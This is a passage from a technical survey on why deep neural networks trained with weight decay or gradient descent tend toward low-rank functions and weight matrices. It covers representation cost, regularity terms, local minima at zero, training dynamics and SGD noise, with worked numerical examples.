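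To compare this with an ordinary measure of size, raise the cost per layer to the power L/2 and write N(f) = (R(f; L)/L)^{L/2}. Then doubling f doubles N(f), as it would for a length. A norm also has to satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that N(f + g) is at most N(f) + N(g). The two facts above give only the weaker inequality

N(f + g) ≤ 2^{L/2 − 1} (N(f) + N(g)).

The factor is 1 at depth 2, 2 at depth 4 and 16 at depth 10. A quantity that satisfies the triangle inequality up to a constant factor is called a quasi-norm, although N is strictly a quasi-seminorm because constant functions have size zero. Ongie and Parhi proved that the functions with finite N form a complete space if a function's value at one fixed point also counts towards its size.

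They also showed that N is not a norm when L is above 2 and there are at least two inputs and two outputs. Their proof averages two functions. In a simple version, the first function outputs (max(0, x_1), 0) and the second outputs (0, max(0, x_2)). Each needs only one neuron per layer with weights of size 1, so its cost per layer is 1 at every depth. Their average outputs (½ max(0, x_1), ½ max(0, x_2)). Where both inputs are positive, the Jacobian of the average has two singular values of ½, so the average's cost per layer is at least 2 · (½)^{2/L}. Running the two networks side by side reaches this value, which exceeds 1 at every depth above 2. The value is the same as the penalty per layer for the average of the two rank-1 matrices in the linear case.

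So the functions with a penalty per layer of at most 1 do not form a convex set, since the set contains two functions but not their average. For the same reason, the penalty favours few dimensions at moderate depths as well as in the limit. Above depth 2, two directions at half strength incur a larger penalty than one at full strength.

Ongie and Parhi needed a stronger inequality to cover functions that no finite network computes but that a sequence of networks approaches. Such a sequence can converge while its derivatives keep oscillating, so a bound on each network's derivative does not automatically hold for the limit. Bounds on the product of the k largest singular values do, so they used those. The AI system ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro provided the first proof that the set is not convex, and another, Claude Fable 5, suggested stating the bound on products as a separate result. That result let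 Ongie and Parhi extend the Jacobian-rank lower bound to the limit functions, which they had tried before without success.

Ongie and Parhi present the failure of convexity as mathematical support for the view that norms may not explain the bias of deep networks, a view that Razin and Cohen had reached by studying training without a penalty. The support is limited because Ongie and Parhi leave open whether, at each depth, some true norm stays within a constant factor of N.

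### Networks with one nonlinear layer

The limit depends on where the nonlinear layers are. In 2022, Ongie and Willett studied networks that are linear except for a single ReLU layer. In a comparison of networks with equal capacity, Parkinson, Ongie and Willett showed that the cost per layer of such single-ReLU networks tends to a third kind of rank, the index rank. This is the number of independent input directions the function depends on.

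The linear formula explains the result when the linear layers come first. Let M be the product of their weight matrices, so that the network computes x ↦ V σ(Mx + b) + c. As the number of linear layers grows, their penalty per layer tends to the rank of M. This rank cannot be smaller than the index rank, because the output depends on x only through Mx. It need not be larger, because projecting x onto the directions that affect the output before applying M does not change the function.

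The function max(0, x_1) + max(0, x_2) + ⋯ + max(0, x_10) depends on ten input directions, so its index rank is 10. With a ReLU after every hidden layer, the first two layers can compute the whole sum and the rest can copy one number, so the penalty per layer tends to 1 as depth grows. If linear layers come before the only ReLU layer, they have to carry all ten inputs, and the penalty per layer tends to 10. In the network with linear layers, the penalty therefore favours functions of few input directions even when there is only one output.

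### What the weight matrices look like

The construction behind the upper bound has a distinctive shape, with a few layers at each end and a long stretch of copying layers between them. Jacot proved in 2023 that any network whose penalty is close enough to the minimum has weight matrices of roughly this kind. Suppose the total penalty is at most kL + c and the Jacobian has rank k at some input x. Then each W_ℓ is close to a matrix whose k nonzero singular values all equal 1. The squared distances between the two, summed over all L layers, come to at most

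c − 2 ln |Jf(x)|_+,

where |Jf(x)|_+ is the product of the nonzero singular values of the Jacobian.

The proof defines each layer's excess as the sum of its squared weights, minus k, minus 2 ln of the product of its k largest singular values. Each of these k singular values s contributes s² − 1 − 2 ln s, which is at least (s − 1)² because ln s ≤ s − 1. Each remaining singular value contributes its square. So the excess is at least the squared distance from W_ℓ to the nearest matrix with k singular values equal to 1 and the rest 0. To bound the total excess, call the product of a matrix's k largest singular values its top-k product. The top-k product of several matrices multiplied together is at most the product of their individual top-k products, and the ReLUs cannot increase it because they only switch neurons off. The logarithms of the L layers' top-k products therefore sum to at least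 ln |Jf(x)|_+, and the excesses sum to at most c − 2 ln |Jf(x)|_+.

This total does not grow with depth, so the average squared distance per layer falls like 1/L. In most layers, k singular values are within order L^{−1/2} of 1 and the others are at most of order L^{−1/2}. If the total is 5, for example, the other singular values are at most 0.32 in at least half of the layers of a network of depth 100. At depth 10,000, this bound is 0.03.

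The theorem applies to any weights with a small enough total, including a local minimum or a point where training stopped early. But it does not show where the exceptional layers are, and it does not rule out a few of them interrupting the copying stretch. It also requires the cost per layer to approach the Jacobian rank. If the conjecture is right, the map of the plane has a cost near 2L but a Jacobian rank of 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it.

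### When the features are low-dimensional too

Even when the weight matrices have nearly rank k, the data can occupy more than about k dimensions inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input features by its weight matrix. If those features are very large, a singular value of order L^{−1/2} beyond the k largest can still produce a large component in an extra direction.

Linear networks avoid this problem. In their lowest-penalty factorisation, every layer stretches direction i by the same factor σ_i^{1/L}, so the size of the features along each direction stays between its input and output values. For ReLU networks, Jacot found a function whose lowest-penalty representations stretch the features without limit as the depth grows. On the unit cube, it sends (x, y, z) to (x, y, z + a·max(0, x − y)) for a constant a. Its bottleneck rank is 3. A network can compute it with copying layers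 and one extra neuron in the middle that outputs a multiple of max(0, x − y). For a = 1, the weights into and out of that neuron add 3 to the penalty.

A deep network can make this extra penalty almost disappear. Each layer in the first half multiplies x and y by e^ε and z by e^{−2ε}, and the layers in the second half reverse this. In the middle, x and y are large, so the extra neuron needs only small incoming weights to compute their difference, and z is tiny, so the neuron needs only a small outgoing weight to shift it. These weights shrink exponentially in Lε. The stretching itself adds only about 12Lε² to the penalty, because the first-order changes of the three factors cancel. If ε = L^{−γ} with ½ < γ < 1, then Lε² tends to zero while Lε grows without limit, so the total penalty approaches 3L.

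With the best choice of ε in this construction, the extra penalty at depth 100 falls from 3 to about 0.75, and the middle layers enlarge x and y by a factor of about 2.4. At depth 10,000, the extra penalty is about 0.04 and the factor is about 13. Jacot also proved that no sequence of networks can approach a total of 3L if the stretching in its layers stays within a fixed limit.

To exclude such cases, Jacot also requires the size of the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, to be at most a constant times L. For one input x, this size is the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every weight. Each layer contributes the squared length of the features that enter it, multiplied by the sum of the squared derivatives of the network's output with respect to that layer's output.

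Under this condition the features cannot be large in many layers. The total penalty is close to kL, so the early layers can have enlarged the k directions that matter by at most a constant factor overall, and the later layers must still carry them to the output at full size. The second factor in each layer's contribution to the kernel is therefore at least some positive constant. If the kernel is at most a constant times L, the squared lengths of the features, summed over the layers, must also be at most a constant times L. Combining this bound with the theorem on weight matrices gives the result for features. It assumes that the Jacobian has rank k at every data point and that, at every neuron, the squares of the incoming weights and the bias sum to the same value as the squares of the outgoing weights. The condition on the neurons holds at every local minimum of the penalised loss. Under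 these assumptions, the data occupy k dimensions up to a remainder of order L^{−1/2} in all but a small fraction of the layers.

The stretched network above violates the kernel condition by a wide margin. For an input with three equal coordinates, at depth 100 a layer in the middle contributes about 40 times as much to the kernel as it would without stretching, and at depth 10,000 about a million times as much. Most of the increase comes from the tiny third coordinate, because the later layers magnify any error in it.

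The step size can enforce the condition. Gradient descent with step size η settles only at points where the curvature of the loss is less than 2/η in every direction. For squared error, at weights that fit the data, the largest curvature equals the largest eigenvalue of the kernel on the training set, divided by the number of examples. So a step size proportional to 1/L rules out solutions whose kernel grows faster than L. This is the largest step size that still allows training to reach non-trivial functions, since their kernels all grow at least as fast as L. The penalty alone accounts for the low rank of the weight matrices, but Jacot's proof for the features also needs the step size, which is part of training rather than the penalty.

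### The structure in trained networks

Jacot looked for this structure in a ReLU network of depth 13 and width 100, trained with squared error on 500 examples with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. The penalty was λ = 0.05/L times the sum of squared weights. Each example came from 15 hidden random numbers. One random two-layer ReLU network mapped all 15 to the inputs, and another mapped the first few to the outputs.

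After training, the features in the middle layers had about four singular values of noticeable size. Jacot also compared the numbers before and after the ReLU, and the relative difference was almost zero in these layers and large only near the ends of the network. The ReLU has no effect in a copying layer either, because the numbers it passes on are already positive.

The penalty per layer at the end of training was about 6. If four dimensions pass through the middle, copying them accounts for 4 of this, and the two ends of the network account for the other 2, or 26 in total across the 13 layers. The theorem on weight matrices would then allow an average squared distance from the pattern of about 2 per layer, unless the singular values of the Jacobian are large. This bound is too loose to predict anything, and the trained network matched the pattern more closely than it requires. Training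 had probably not finished, because Jacot stopped most runs before the size of the weights had settled.

The experiment is good evidence for a stretch of copying layers, but weaker evidence that the network found the right number of dimensions. The results caption gives the true function's rank as 4, but according to the set-up description, the outputs depend on the first five hidden numbers. If that description is right, the network used one dimension fewer than the function that generated the data.

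In a later experiment, we can identify what the few surviving dimensions represent. Jacot trained a network of depth 25 and width 200 to predict how the loss of a much simpler model would fall during training, given only that model's starting vector v. The simple model was learning to match a fixed direction w. Apart from a little noise, its loss during training depends on only two numbers, the squared component of v along w and the squared distance of v from the axis through w. The function to learn therefore has a bottleneck rank of 2, however many entries v has.

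The weight matrices in the middle of the trained network had two singular values that stood out from the rest. In the second hidden layer, starting vectors that differed only by a rotation about w had nearly the same features. In the sixth layer, Jacot plotted the features along their first two dimensions and traced the simple model's training paths through them. The paths did not cross, as one would expect if those two dimensions contain everything needed to predict the next step. The network had learned two numbers equivalent to the two that determine the answer and had discarded the rotation, which has no effect on the loss.

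## Finite depth and the scaling of the penalty

As depth goes to infinity, the penalty per layer tends to a rank, so two functions of the same rank have the same penalty per layer in the limit. At the finite depths used in practice, the penalty also depends on how steep and how curved the function is, and this can outweigh the rank. The rank of the best network therefore depends on the depth, on λ, and on whether λ is divided by the depth.

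### The expansion for matrices

For a positive number s, s^{2/L} equals e^{(2/L) ln s}. Putting t = (2/L) ln s into the series e^t = 1 + t + t²/2 + ⋯ gives

s^{2/L} = 1 + (2/L) ln s + (2/L²)(ln s)² + ⋯

The representation cost of a linear network is L times the sum of s^{2/L} over the nonzero singular values s_1, …, s_k of its matrix A. So

R(A; L) = kL + 2 ln(s_1 ⋯ s_k) + (2/L)((ln s_1)² + ⋯ + (ln s_k)²) + ⋯

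The leading term is L times the rank. The next term, called the regularity term, does not change with depth. For a matrix, it is twice the logarithm of the product of the nonzero singular values.

With singular values 4 and 1 at depth 10, the exact cost is 10 · (4^{0.2} + 1) = 23.20. The rank and regularity terms together give 20 + 2 ln 4 = 22.77. The third term adds 0.2 · (ln 4)² = 0.38, which brings the total to 23.16.

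The regularity term distinguishes between matrices of equal rank. In the earlier example with two missing entries, the all-ones matrix and the completion with 2 and ½ both have rank 1. Their singular values are 2 and 2.5, so their regularity terms are 1.39 and 1.83, and the all-ones matrix has the smaller penalty at every large depth. Jacot also points out that the rank alone cannot explain where gradient descent stops, because the rank is constant almost everywhere and so, unlike the regularity term, has no slope. The third term grows when a singular value is far from 1 in either direction, which discourages extreme stretching.

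The expansion is accurate only when every |ln s| is well below L/2. At depth 10, the exact penalty on a singular value of 0.01 is 3.98, while the first two terms give 0.79. As s shrinks to zero, the exact penalty also goes to zero, but the two-term value goes to minus infinity. The expansion is therefore useful for comparing matrices with moderate singular values, but not for describing a matrix that is close to losing rank.

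### The expansion for ReLU networks

Jacot proposed the same form for a nonlinear function f:

R(f; L) ≈ kL + Q(f) + (term of order 1/L),

where k is the limit of the cost per layer and Q(f) is the regularity term. The series is an approximation modelled on the linear case, since no exact formula exists to expand. He did prove several properties of Q.

The regularity term limits how steep the function can be. Take an input x where the Jacobian has exactly k nonzero singular values s_1, …, s_k. The linear formula gives R(f; L) ≥ L(s_1^{2/L} + ⋯ + s_k^{2/L}), as in the proof about infinite depth. Subtracting kL leaves the sum of L(s_i^{2/L} − 1), and each of these is at least 2 ln s_i because e^t ≥ 1 + t. Hence

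Q(f) ≥ 2 ln(s_1 ⋯ s_k).

Any explicit network for f gives an upper bound. For the function (|x_1|, |x_1|), an earlier construction had a total penalty of L + 3. Rescaling its layers to have equal penalties lowers the total to L · 2^{3/L}, which is close to L + 3 ln 2 for large L. The regularity term of this function is therefore at most 3 ln 2 = 2.08. It is at least ln 2 = 0.69, because the only nonzero singular value of the Jacobian is √2.

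The regularity term Q is also subadditive under composition. If g, h and h ∘ g all have the same limit k, then Q(h ∘ g) is at most Q(g) + Q(h), because a network for h can follow a network for g and their penalties add. Likewise, if the limit of f + g equals the limit of f plus the limit of g, then Q(f + g) is at most Q(f) + Q(g).

Q measures more than steepness. A network that returns every point of a V-shaped curve in the plane unchanged does not stretch the curve, so the bound from the Jacobian is zero. But Jacot proved that the regularity term of a function that copies a k-dimensional set is zero only if the set is flat. The V is not flat, so the regularity term for copying it is positive. The penalty therefore favours deep networks that straighten curved data before passing it through many layers.

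### How depth picks the rank

Suppose λ is tiny, so that the best network fits the data almost exactly and has the smallest weights among those that do. Let Q_k be the smallest regularity term among the functions of rank k that fit. The total penalty for rank k is then about kL + Q_k, which is a straight line in L with slope k. Lower ranks have flatter lines but may start higher, since squeezing the data through fewer dimensions can require a steeper function. Rank j replaces a higher rank k at a depth of about

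L = (Q_j − Q_k)/(k − j).

This rule underestimates the crossover depth for the earlier matrix with first row (0.1, 1) and second row (1, ?). The penalty of its rank-1 completion fell below that of the rank-2 completion with 0.5 as the missing entry between depths 6 and 7. The regularity terms are 4.63 for the rank-1 completion and −0.10 for the rank-2 completion, so the rule predicts a depth of 4.7. Including the third term changes the prediction to 6.4.

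λ does not appear in the rule. Depth alone sets the exchange rate between dimensions and regularity, with one dimension worth L units of the regularity term. In a ReLU network some rank-1 function always fits, so a deep enough network always has a rank-1 minimum-norm solution, although Q_1 grows with the number of data points.

When λ is not tiny, the data loss C also matters. Jacot writes the problem as a choice among ranks. For each k, one finds the rank-k function that minimises C(f) + λQ(f) and adds λkL to that minimum. One then picks the k with the lowest total. The search within each rank does not involve L, so adding layers leaves the best rank-2 function roughly as it was and only raises the penalty for having rank 2.

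### Summed and averaged penalties

That formulation uses the summed penalty, λ times the sum of squared weights, so each extra dimension adds about λL to the objective at depth L. As depth grows, the network keeps fewer dimensions and eventually none. The averaged penalty divides the sum by L, so each dimension adds about λ at every depth, while the coefficient on the regularity term falls to λ/L.

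Suppose a linear network has to learn a fully known matrix with singular values 1 and 0.2. The loss is squared error, and λ = 0.001. Dropping a direction with singular value y adds y² to the error, while keeping it adds about λL to the summed penalty, so the network should keep the direction only while λL is less than y². By this estimate, the weaker direction should be dropped at a depth of about 40 and the stronger one at about 1,000.

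Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, derived the exact switching point. The best network of depth L > 2 keeps the direction as long as λ is below

y^{2−2/L} (L − 2)^{1−2/L} / (L − 1)^{2−2/L}.

For large L this is close to y²/L, which agrees with the estimate. In the example, the best network keeps the weaker direction up to depth 43 and drops it at depth 44. At depth 43 the network still computes 0.195 where the target is 0.2. The best network drops the stronger direction just after depth 1,000.

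The table lists the largest λ at which the best network keeps each direction. The values for the averaged penalty are L times those for the summed penalty and agree with a threshold in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*.

| Depth | Summed, strength 0.2 | Summed, strength 1 | Averaged, strength 0.2 | Averaged, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
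| 4 | 0.024 | 0.27 | 0.097 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.0056 | 0.10 | 0.056 | 1.01 |
| 40 | 0.0011 | 0.025 | 0.043 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.00041 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 1.00 |

Under the averaged penalty, the thresholds approach y² as depth grows, here 0.04 and 1, so λ = 0.001 keeps both directions at any depth. Under the summed penalty, they keep falling as 1/L, so adding layers without changing λ strengthens the penalty on rank.

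Depth also makes it easier to keep a strong direction and drop a weak one, which requires λ to lie between their thresholds. The upper threshold is 5 times the lower one at depth 2 and 18 times at depth 10. For very deep networks this factor approaches 25, the square of the ratio between the two strengths.

These numbers are for inputs that vary equally in all directions. In the more general case that Ladewig and colleagues solve, y² becomes η²/κ, where κ is the variance of the input along the direction and η is its covariance with the output. The penalty of λL per dimension also applies only when every layer needs weights to copy the data, and a skip connection copies the data without weights.

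### Why the all-zero network is a trap

Training may not reach the best network, because from depth 3 onwards the penalty makes the all-zero network a local minimum, as in the earlier example with three single weights. In a network of depth L, weights of size ε can lower the data loss by an amount of order ε^L, but they raise the penalty by an amount of order ε². When L is above 2 and ε is small enough, the rise in the penalty is larger than the fall in the data loss. The all-zero network is therefore a local minimum for every positive λ, however well a network with larger weights could fit the data.

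At depth 2 both changes are of order ε², so the outcome depends on their sizes. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) studies linear networks with one output and random noise on the neurons. It proves that with one hidden layer, zero is the best solution if the penalty is strong compared with the correlation between input and output, and otherwise is not even a local minimum. With two or more hidden layers, zero is always a local minimum.

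We can work out how close to zero a network has to start to be caught. Suppose all L layers stretch one direction by the same factor w, and the target strength is 1. Under the summed penalty the objective is (1 − w^L)² + λLw², and its slope is zero where

(1 − w^L) w^{L−2} = λ.

If w starts below the smaller solution, gradient descent shrinks it to zero. For λ = 0.001 this threshold is 0.001 at depth 3, 0.42 at depth 10, 0.74 at depth 25 and 0.93 at depth 100. Dividing λ by the depth helps only a little, lowering the thresholds at depths 10, 25 and 100 to 0.32, 0.64 and 0.89. Whichever way the penalty is scaled, each layer of a very deep network has to pass on nearly the full signal from the start to avoid shrinking to zero.

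Real networks start from random weights, whose layers are not lined up in this way. Ziyin and colleagues estimate that common starting schemes place the weights roughly 1/√width from zero, and that the trap can be wider than that distance when inputs and outputs are only weakly correlated. They also increased the penalty on ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Beyond some penalty strength, the network performed no better than a model that had learned nothing, whereas the performance of a plain linear regression never fell that far.

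The solutions that fit the data do not disappear as the depth grows. Ladewig and colleagues also calculated the λ above which a direction has no non-zero minimum. Under the summed penalty, this threshold tends to y²/4 as L grows, because only the regularity term in the expansion pulls a singular value towards zero, and that term does not grow with depth. Copying a dimension adds a constant λL to the penalty, whatever the size of its singular value.

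In the example with strengths 1 and 0.2, the limits for deep networks are 0.25 and 0.01, both above λ = 0.001. So at every depth above 2 there are three local minima, of the same kinds as in the earlier example at depth 4. At depth 2,000 the objective is about 4.0 for the network that keeps both strengths and 1.04 for the all-zero network. Gradient descent without noise would still stay at the network that keeps both if it arrived there. Ladewig and colleagues add that noise can carry a network out of a local minimum, but only rarely, because the network has to climb over a barrier.

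Greater depth changes which minimum is best, but the starting point determines which one training finds. The norm account can predict the learned rank only when training finds the best minimum. In *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, gradient descent on random target matrices at depths 3 and 4 ended at zero once λ exceeded the predicted threshold. But the experiments reached the predicted solutions using an exhaustive search over training settings at each value of λ, which few people who train large networks could run.

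### A sweep over depth

Jacot tested the nonlinear expansion by training ReLU networks of many depths on one artificial task of true rank 2, always with λ = 0.001 and the summed penalty. He measured each network's rank by counting the singular values above 0.1 in its middle weight matrix.

The rank fell in steps as the depth grew. Within each range of depths that gave the same rank k, the sum of squared weights rose linearly with slope k. He examined the singular values of each layer in four networks and found that the bottleneck structure stayed essentially the same within a range, and only the low-rank middle section became longer. Each added layer copied k numbers and so added k to the sum, as the expansion predicts for a function that does not change with depth.

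Beyond depth 25 training failed, and all the weights went to zero. The trap around zero, which widens with depth, is a likelier cause than the penalty per dimension. Copying two dimensions through 26 layers adds 0.052 to the objective. Jacot marked networks with a training error above 0.1 as failures, so a rank-2 network that fitted the data would have had a lower objective than the all-zero network unless its regularity term was larger than about 48. His earlier depth-13 network also learned a similar task at a penalty of 0.05 per dimension, about twice the penalty at which the sweep began to fail.

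The straight lines are strong evidence for the expansion, but weaker evidence that training finds the network with the smallest penalty. A local minimum that keeps the same function as layers are added would also give a line with a whole-number slope. Jacot often found networks with a rank above 2, mainly at smaller depths, and was unsure how to avoid them. He considers them less harmful than networks whose rank is too low, because a function of higher rank can approximate the true function arbitrarily closely.

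### Choosing λ and the depth together

The simplest rule is to use the averaged penalty, or equivalently to keep λL fixed when changing the depth of a network with a summed penalty, so that the penalty for each dimension stays the same. In a linear network, λ should lie between the squared strength of the strongest direction that is only noise and that of the weakest direction worth learning. Shallow networks need the small corrections given in the table.

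No choice of λ can also keep the weight on the regularity term fixed. Under the averaged penalty, doubling the depth halves this weight. For linear networks this matters little, because the data limit how far the rank can fall. A ReLU network, however, can then fit the data with a steep function of too few dimensions, so the depth also needs an upper limit. The crossing rule gives that limit if one knows the regularity terms. Jacot obtained only bounds on them, up to unknown constants, so in practice one has to try several depths.

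The averaged penalty also acts more slowly in deeper networks. According to *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, when a network fits a single number of size 1, the largest curvature of the loss is about 2L, so the step size η has to stay below about 1/L. Weights that contribute nothing to the fit shrink by a fraction 2ηλ/L per step. With λ = 0.001 and the largest stable step size, a network of depth 10 needs about 50,000 steps to shrink these weights to a third of their original size, and a network of depth 100 needs about 5 million. If training stops once the training error is low, the network may therefore have a higher rank than the penalty would eventually produce.

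*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* gives one exceptional value of λ for each singular value of the target. These are the limits at which non-zero minima vanish. At any other λ, gradient descent from a random start almost always reaches a local minimum, and under a mild condition on the layer widths its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step near the end. At an exceptional value it can stall at a flat point that is not a minimum, so these values are worth avoiding.

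Changing λ during training is another way to control the rank. Starting with λ close to zero narrows the trap and lets the network fit the data before the penalty matters. In a deep linear network that has learned the strengths 1 and 0.2, raising the summed λ slightly above 0.01 then removes the weaker direction, because its non-zero minimum no longer exists. The stronger direction remains, with strength 0.99. If λ returns to 0.001, the weaker direction stays at zero, which is a local minimum for it. Two networks with the same data, depth and final λ can therefore end with different ranks, 1 and 2, depending on the values λ took during training.

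## The view that training, not the penalty, lowers the rank

A linear network can end with a low rank even if λ is zero throughout training, provided that its weights start small. This happens because of the speed at which singular values grow, and it is the best evidence for the training account.

### Why large singular values grow first

Take a linear network in which each of the L layers stretches one direction by the same factor w, so that the whole network stretches it by s = w^L. Let g be the rate at which the loss falls as s increases. A small change in one layer's factor changes s by w^{L−1} times as much, so gradient descent with very small steps moves each factor at the speed g·w^{L−1}. All L factors move at once, and s therefore grows at the speed

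L · w^{L−1} · g·w^{L−1} = L g s^{2−2/L}.

Arora and colleagues proved this law for every singular value of the product matrix, with no penalty in the loss. They assumed that the layers start balanced, which is nearly true of small random weights. With a single matrix, the speed at which a singular value s changes does not depend on s. At depth 2 it is proportional to s, and in very deep networks it is nearly proportional to s². With two or more layers, a singular value close to zero therefore barely changes, while larger ones grow faster and the gap widens.

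Suppose a network has to learn a 2 by 2 matrix from one known fact, that the first diagonal entry plus half the second equals 1. Every layer starts as the same small multiple of the identity, and both singular values of the product start at 0.001. The loss gradient for the product's first diagonal entry is twice that for the second. With one layer, training ends with singular values of 0.80 and 0.40. The smaller one ends at 0.031 with two layers, 0.006 with three and 0.004 with four. By then the known fact is satisfied, almost entirely by the larger value, so the smaller one stops growing.

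From depth 3 onwards, the smaller singular value in this example can't exceed a fixed multiple of its starting value, 8 times at depth 3 and 4 times at depth 4. The starting scale therefore determines how much of the weaker direction remains, as λ does in the norm account.

When the data require several directions, the network learns them one after another. *A Dynamics Theory of Implicit Regularization in Deep Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Cao, Qian and colleagues, 2022) describes each stage as an escape from a saddle point, and proves that a network reaches a matrix of rank R after R escapes. If a low-rank matrix already fits the data, training stops there. According to *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), Li and co-authors proved that this process finds the lowest rank that fits, under certain technical conditions.

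When a network with more than two layers is trained with a weight penalty, initial weights small enough to give a very low rank can instead leave training stuck at the local minimum where all the weights are zero.

### Matrix completion without a penalty

Arora and colleagues tested the idea on random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10, with some entries missing. They trained linear networks of depth 2, 3 and 4, starting from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.001. The hidden layers were wide enough to allow any rank. When few entries were known, depths 3 and 4 recovered the missing ones much more accurately than depth 2. When many were known, all three did well.

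They also compared the networks with the exact fit of smallest nuclear norm, which a vanishing penalty selects at depth 2. With few known entries, even the depth-2 network reached a different matrix, with a larger nuclear norm and a lower effective rank. Smaller starting weights strengthened this tendency at depth 2 but made no visible difference at depth 3. This agrees with the example above, where the leftover singular value at depth 3 is already very small.

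Unlike the penalty, training does not always minimise the Schatten quasi-norm in deeper networks. Arora and colleagues proved this for the case where every layer starts as a multiple of the identity and the measurement matrices, which determine what is known about the target matrix, commute. As the starting scale shrinks towards zero, training that fits the data ends at the smallest nuclear norm, whatever the depth.

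The earlier matrix with 1s on the diagonal and two missing entries is an example. If every layer starts as a multiple of the identity, the gradient never changes the missing entries, so training ends at the identity matrix, which has rank 2. At depth 3, the penalty favours the all-ones matrix, which has rank 1. The identity is not a local minimum of the Schatten cost at that depth, because setting both missing entries to the same small nonzero number lowers the cost.

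The theorem rules out the Schatten cost as a general description of what training minimises when λ is zero, even though this start is unusually symmetric and Arora and colleagues' experiments from random weights gave low rank.

### A problem on which every norm grows

Razin and Cohen found a case in which matrices closer to low rank have larger norms. Apart from the order of the rows and columns, it is the earlier 2 by 2 problem in which no exact fit has rank 1. The known entries are 1 at the top right, 1 at the bottom left and 0 at the bottom right. For any x in the remaining corner, the determinant is −1, so the product of the singular values is 1. At x = 0 both singular values are 1, and every Schatten quasi-norm is at its smallest. As x grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks like 1/x, so the matrix comes ever closer to rank 1.

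Gradient descent with infinitely small steps, no penalty and balanced layers cannot change the sign of the determinant, because a singular value slows down as it nears zero and never crosses it. If the determinant starts positive, it stays positive, even though the targets for the three known entries give a determinant of −1. The unknown entry x times the bottom-right entry must therefore exceed the product of the other two. Once the known entries are within 0.01 of their targets, x must be above 98 in absolute value, and within 0.001 it must be above 998. So as the training error goes to zero, the absolute value of x and every norm of the matrix grow without limit.

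With common random starts, the determinant is positive half the time, and the theorem makes no prediction for the other half. The theorem also assumes that the training error reaches zero. Razin and Cohen proved this only for depth 2 starting from a multiple of the identity, and otherwise checked it by experiment. If the known entry is a small number ε instead of 0, their lower bound on the norms is finite and proportional to 1/|ε|, so the effect fades gradually as ε moves away from 0.

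Adding a penalty still does not let the determinant change sign. Under the same idealised conditions, the penalty shrinks each singular value at a rate proportional to its size, so it cannot take the value through zero either. The minimum-norm solution, on which the norm account relies, has determinant −1, so training with a penalty cannot reach it from the half of starts with a positive determinant, however small λ is. Larger steps, noise and unbalanced layers can break this restriction, so it is less strict in practice.

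### Low rank before training starts

Some of the bias is present before the first training step. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) drew 4,096 sets of random weights for networks with 32 neurons per layer and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers. They fed each network 256 random inputs and measured the effective rank of the matrix of similarities between the resulting features. They defined effective rank as the entropy of the singular values divided by their sum, which is high when the values are equal and zero when only one is nonzero. The effective rank fell as depth increased, in both linear and ReLU networks.

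Random matrices stretch some directions more than others, and multiplying many of them compounds the difference, even without a penalty or gradient updates. If every layer stretched one direction 0.9 times as much as another, the first would be about 0.19 times the size of the second after 16 layers.

Huh and colleagues conjecture that a larger share of weight settings gives low-rank features in deeper networks, so almost any search is likely to find one of these settings. They fitted linear networks with momentum, Adam, an evolutionary method and plain random search, and deeper networks ended with lower effective rank under all four. They also started networks at high or low rank and found that the final rank depended mostly on depth. Random search follows no gradient, so the slow growth of small singular values under gradient descent cannot be the whole explanation. These results suggest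 that the architecture itself lowers the rank, which is a problem for explanations based on either the penalty or training.

One of Huh and colleagues' experiments may only reflect a limitation of the optimiser. Deep ReLU networks failed to fit high-rank linear functions that shallow networks fitted perfectly. The failure persisted across a wide range of training settings, but Huh and colleagues concede that a better optimiser might fit such functions.

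### Noise and one-way jumps

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch at each step, which makes training noisy. Wang and Jacot studied this noise in matrix completion with linear networks of depth greater than 2. Their result depends on the weight penalty they used. Without a penalty, every example has zero gradient at a perfect fit, so the noise disappears. A penalty keeps the fit slightly imperfect, so the gradients still differ between examples and the noise remains.

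SGD can provably jump from a local minimum of higher rank to one of lower rank, and provably cannot jump back when λ and the step size are small enough. It cannot jump back because each direction has its own trap around zero. Once every layer stretches a direction only slightly, the penalty outweighs the effect of the data whichever example SGD draws, so the network does not recover that direction.

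A jump occurs when SGD, by chance, draws its examples from just a few columns of the matrix for a long time. Only the penalty then acts on the weights of the other columns, and they shrink to almost nothing. The theorem's lower bound on the probability of this is tiny, because the run of draws has to last roughly 1/(λη) steps, where η is the step size. For a 2 by 2 matrix with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, that is about 50 steps, ignoring constants, and the chance of drawing from the same column 50 times in a row is about one in 10^15.

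Jumps came much sooner in practice. Wang and Jacot used a 2 by 2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal, 0.25 at the bottom left and one missing entry, which must be 4 for the matrix to have rank 1. A depth-3 network trained on this matrix jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. They also copied the network at various times and trained the copies with a much smaller λ and η. Copies made before the jump ended at rank 2, while those made after it filled in the missing entry correctly.

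Depth made jumps more likely. With 0.1 in place of 0.25, which requires a missing entry of 10, none of five depth-3 networks jumped in the first 5,000 steps, but all five depth-4 networks did.

The theorem assumes that SGD draws each example independently, but practitioners usually shuffle the data and go through it once per epoch. Given unlimited time, SGD also ends at rank 1 or below whatever the data, so the benefit depends on stopping training before the rank falls too low. Still, the result weakens the norm account even with a penalty, because the ranks SGD reaches depend on the noise as well as on the penalised loss.

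### Batch size and the rank of weight matrices

*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) describes a second way in which noise and the penalty together limit rank. The argument applies to the weight matrices of almost any network, including those with skip connections. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so its rank is at most 1. The gradient from a batch of B examples therefore has rank at most B.

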